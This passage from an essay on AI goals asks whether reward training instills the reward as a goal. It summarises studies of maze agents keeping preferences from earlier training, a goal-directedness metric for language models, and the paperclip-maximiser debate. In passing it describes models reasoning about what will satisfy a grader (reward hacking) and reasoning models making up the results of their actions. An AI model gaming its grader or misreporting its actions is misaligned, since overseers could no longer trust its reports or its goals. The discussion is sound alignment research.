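*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between a state that an agent aims for and a measure of the agent's success. In those terms, a verifier is a measure of success during training, and the trained model may aim for something else.

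Turner's argument covers the family of algorithms that includes PPO, which GRPO modifies, but Turner says the essay doesn't analyse the effect of pretraining. Pretraining matters because it exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If the model sometimes reasons about what will satisfy the grader, and this raises its score, training will strengthen that reasoning. A high score doesn't show whether the reward has become the model's goal.

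### Goals left over from earlier training

Researchers can test what goals an agent has acquired by offering it choices it never faced in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did this with 108 agents, which were small image-processing networks that moved through mazes. Training rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and most agents then had a second stage of training with another goal. The researchers tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

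The agents could have wandered about aimlessly, since the training in this part of the study had never asked them to choose between objects. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the agent's chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second.

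Their explanation treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified example, that level is 6, every feature starts at zero, and training raises a goal's two features equally. The table shows what happens to an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

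| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The agent in the second row reaches black crosses reliably and would score highly in its latest training. But if it sees both a black cross and a red cross, it will choose the red one about 82% of the time. Black gained little value because the cross shape already supplied half of the total the agent needed.

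The actual agents showed the same general pattern: a repeated feature became stronger and kept a new one from gaining much value. The order of training had a fairly small effect, and a version of the explanation that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used one network design, one algorithm and one run per training sequence, so the results may not carry over to language models. But the results show that an agent can become competent at a new objective while keeping preferences from an old one.

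### Measuring goal-directedness

A model can also have an ability and fail to use it for the goal it has been given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

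In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could measure a single block and used the result to estimate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17, and the model's towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, even if a tower taller than 17 centimetres was possible.

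Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The study left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their actions. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the distinction is still useful. Rewarding a model for the tower's height could teach it to take more measurements, which would raise its score without giving it a new skill.

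Even a perfect score wouldn't show what an agent's final goal is. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent with some other goal might behave as asked because doing so serves that goal. Failure doesn't rule out a goal either, because the agent may lack the ability to achieve it. They therefore looked at GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as well as its moves. From that activity they reconstructed a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. This is better evidence than success alone that the model was representing and pursuing the goal, but the goal came from the prompt, and a different prompt could replace it.

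### From puzzles to the open world

A model that learns an invented puzzle can serve one unfamiliar objective under very favorable conditions. The puzzle has a definite end, a program can check the solution, and the model can fail thousands of times with little consequence. Someone who wanted a model to pursue a strange goal in the world would lack most of these advantages. Many actions can't be undone, and it may take years to find out whether a plan has worked.

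Errors also accumulate. A model that solves 99% of puzzles would complete only 13% of projects that required 200 such successes in a row, if it could never recover from a failure. Real projects usually allow some recovery, but short puzzles may hardly test the ability to notice and repair mistakes.

A puzzle also gives the model little chance to do anything except solve it. If the only object in a maze is a red cross, an agent that wants crosses behaves the same as one that wants red things. The world outside the puzzle contains many more objects and instructions, any of which might bring out a preference from earlier training. An agent has a strange final goal only if it would keep pursuing that goal when it had other options and nobody was rewarding it.

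Heylighen goes further and argues that no agent could carry out a plan to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. The obstacles include hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, and solving one problem can create another, as when replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust. That is true, but an agent can be effective without removing every obstacle. People run factories without first listing everything that might go wrong.

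Direct evidence about open-ended work is scarce. Heylighen cites early results from 2026 in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Models are improving fast enough that this comparison may soon be out of date, and it did not cover strange goals.

Failure at a strange puzzle is also weak evidence. The puzzle may require a procedure that nobody has written down, while a strange real-world goal might need only ordinary skills such as engineering and persuasion. A model could do badly at an invented game and still be able to run a paperclip factory.
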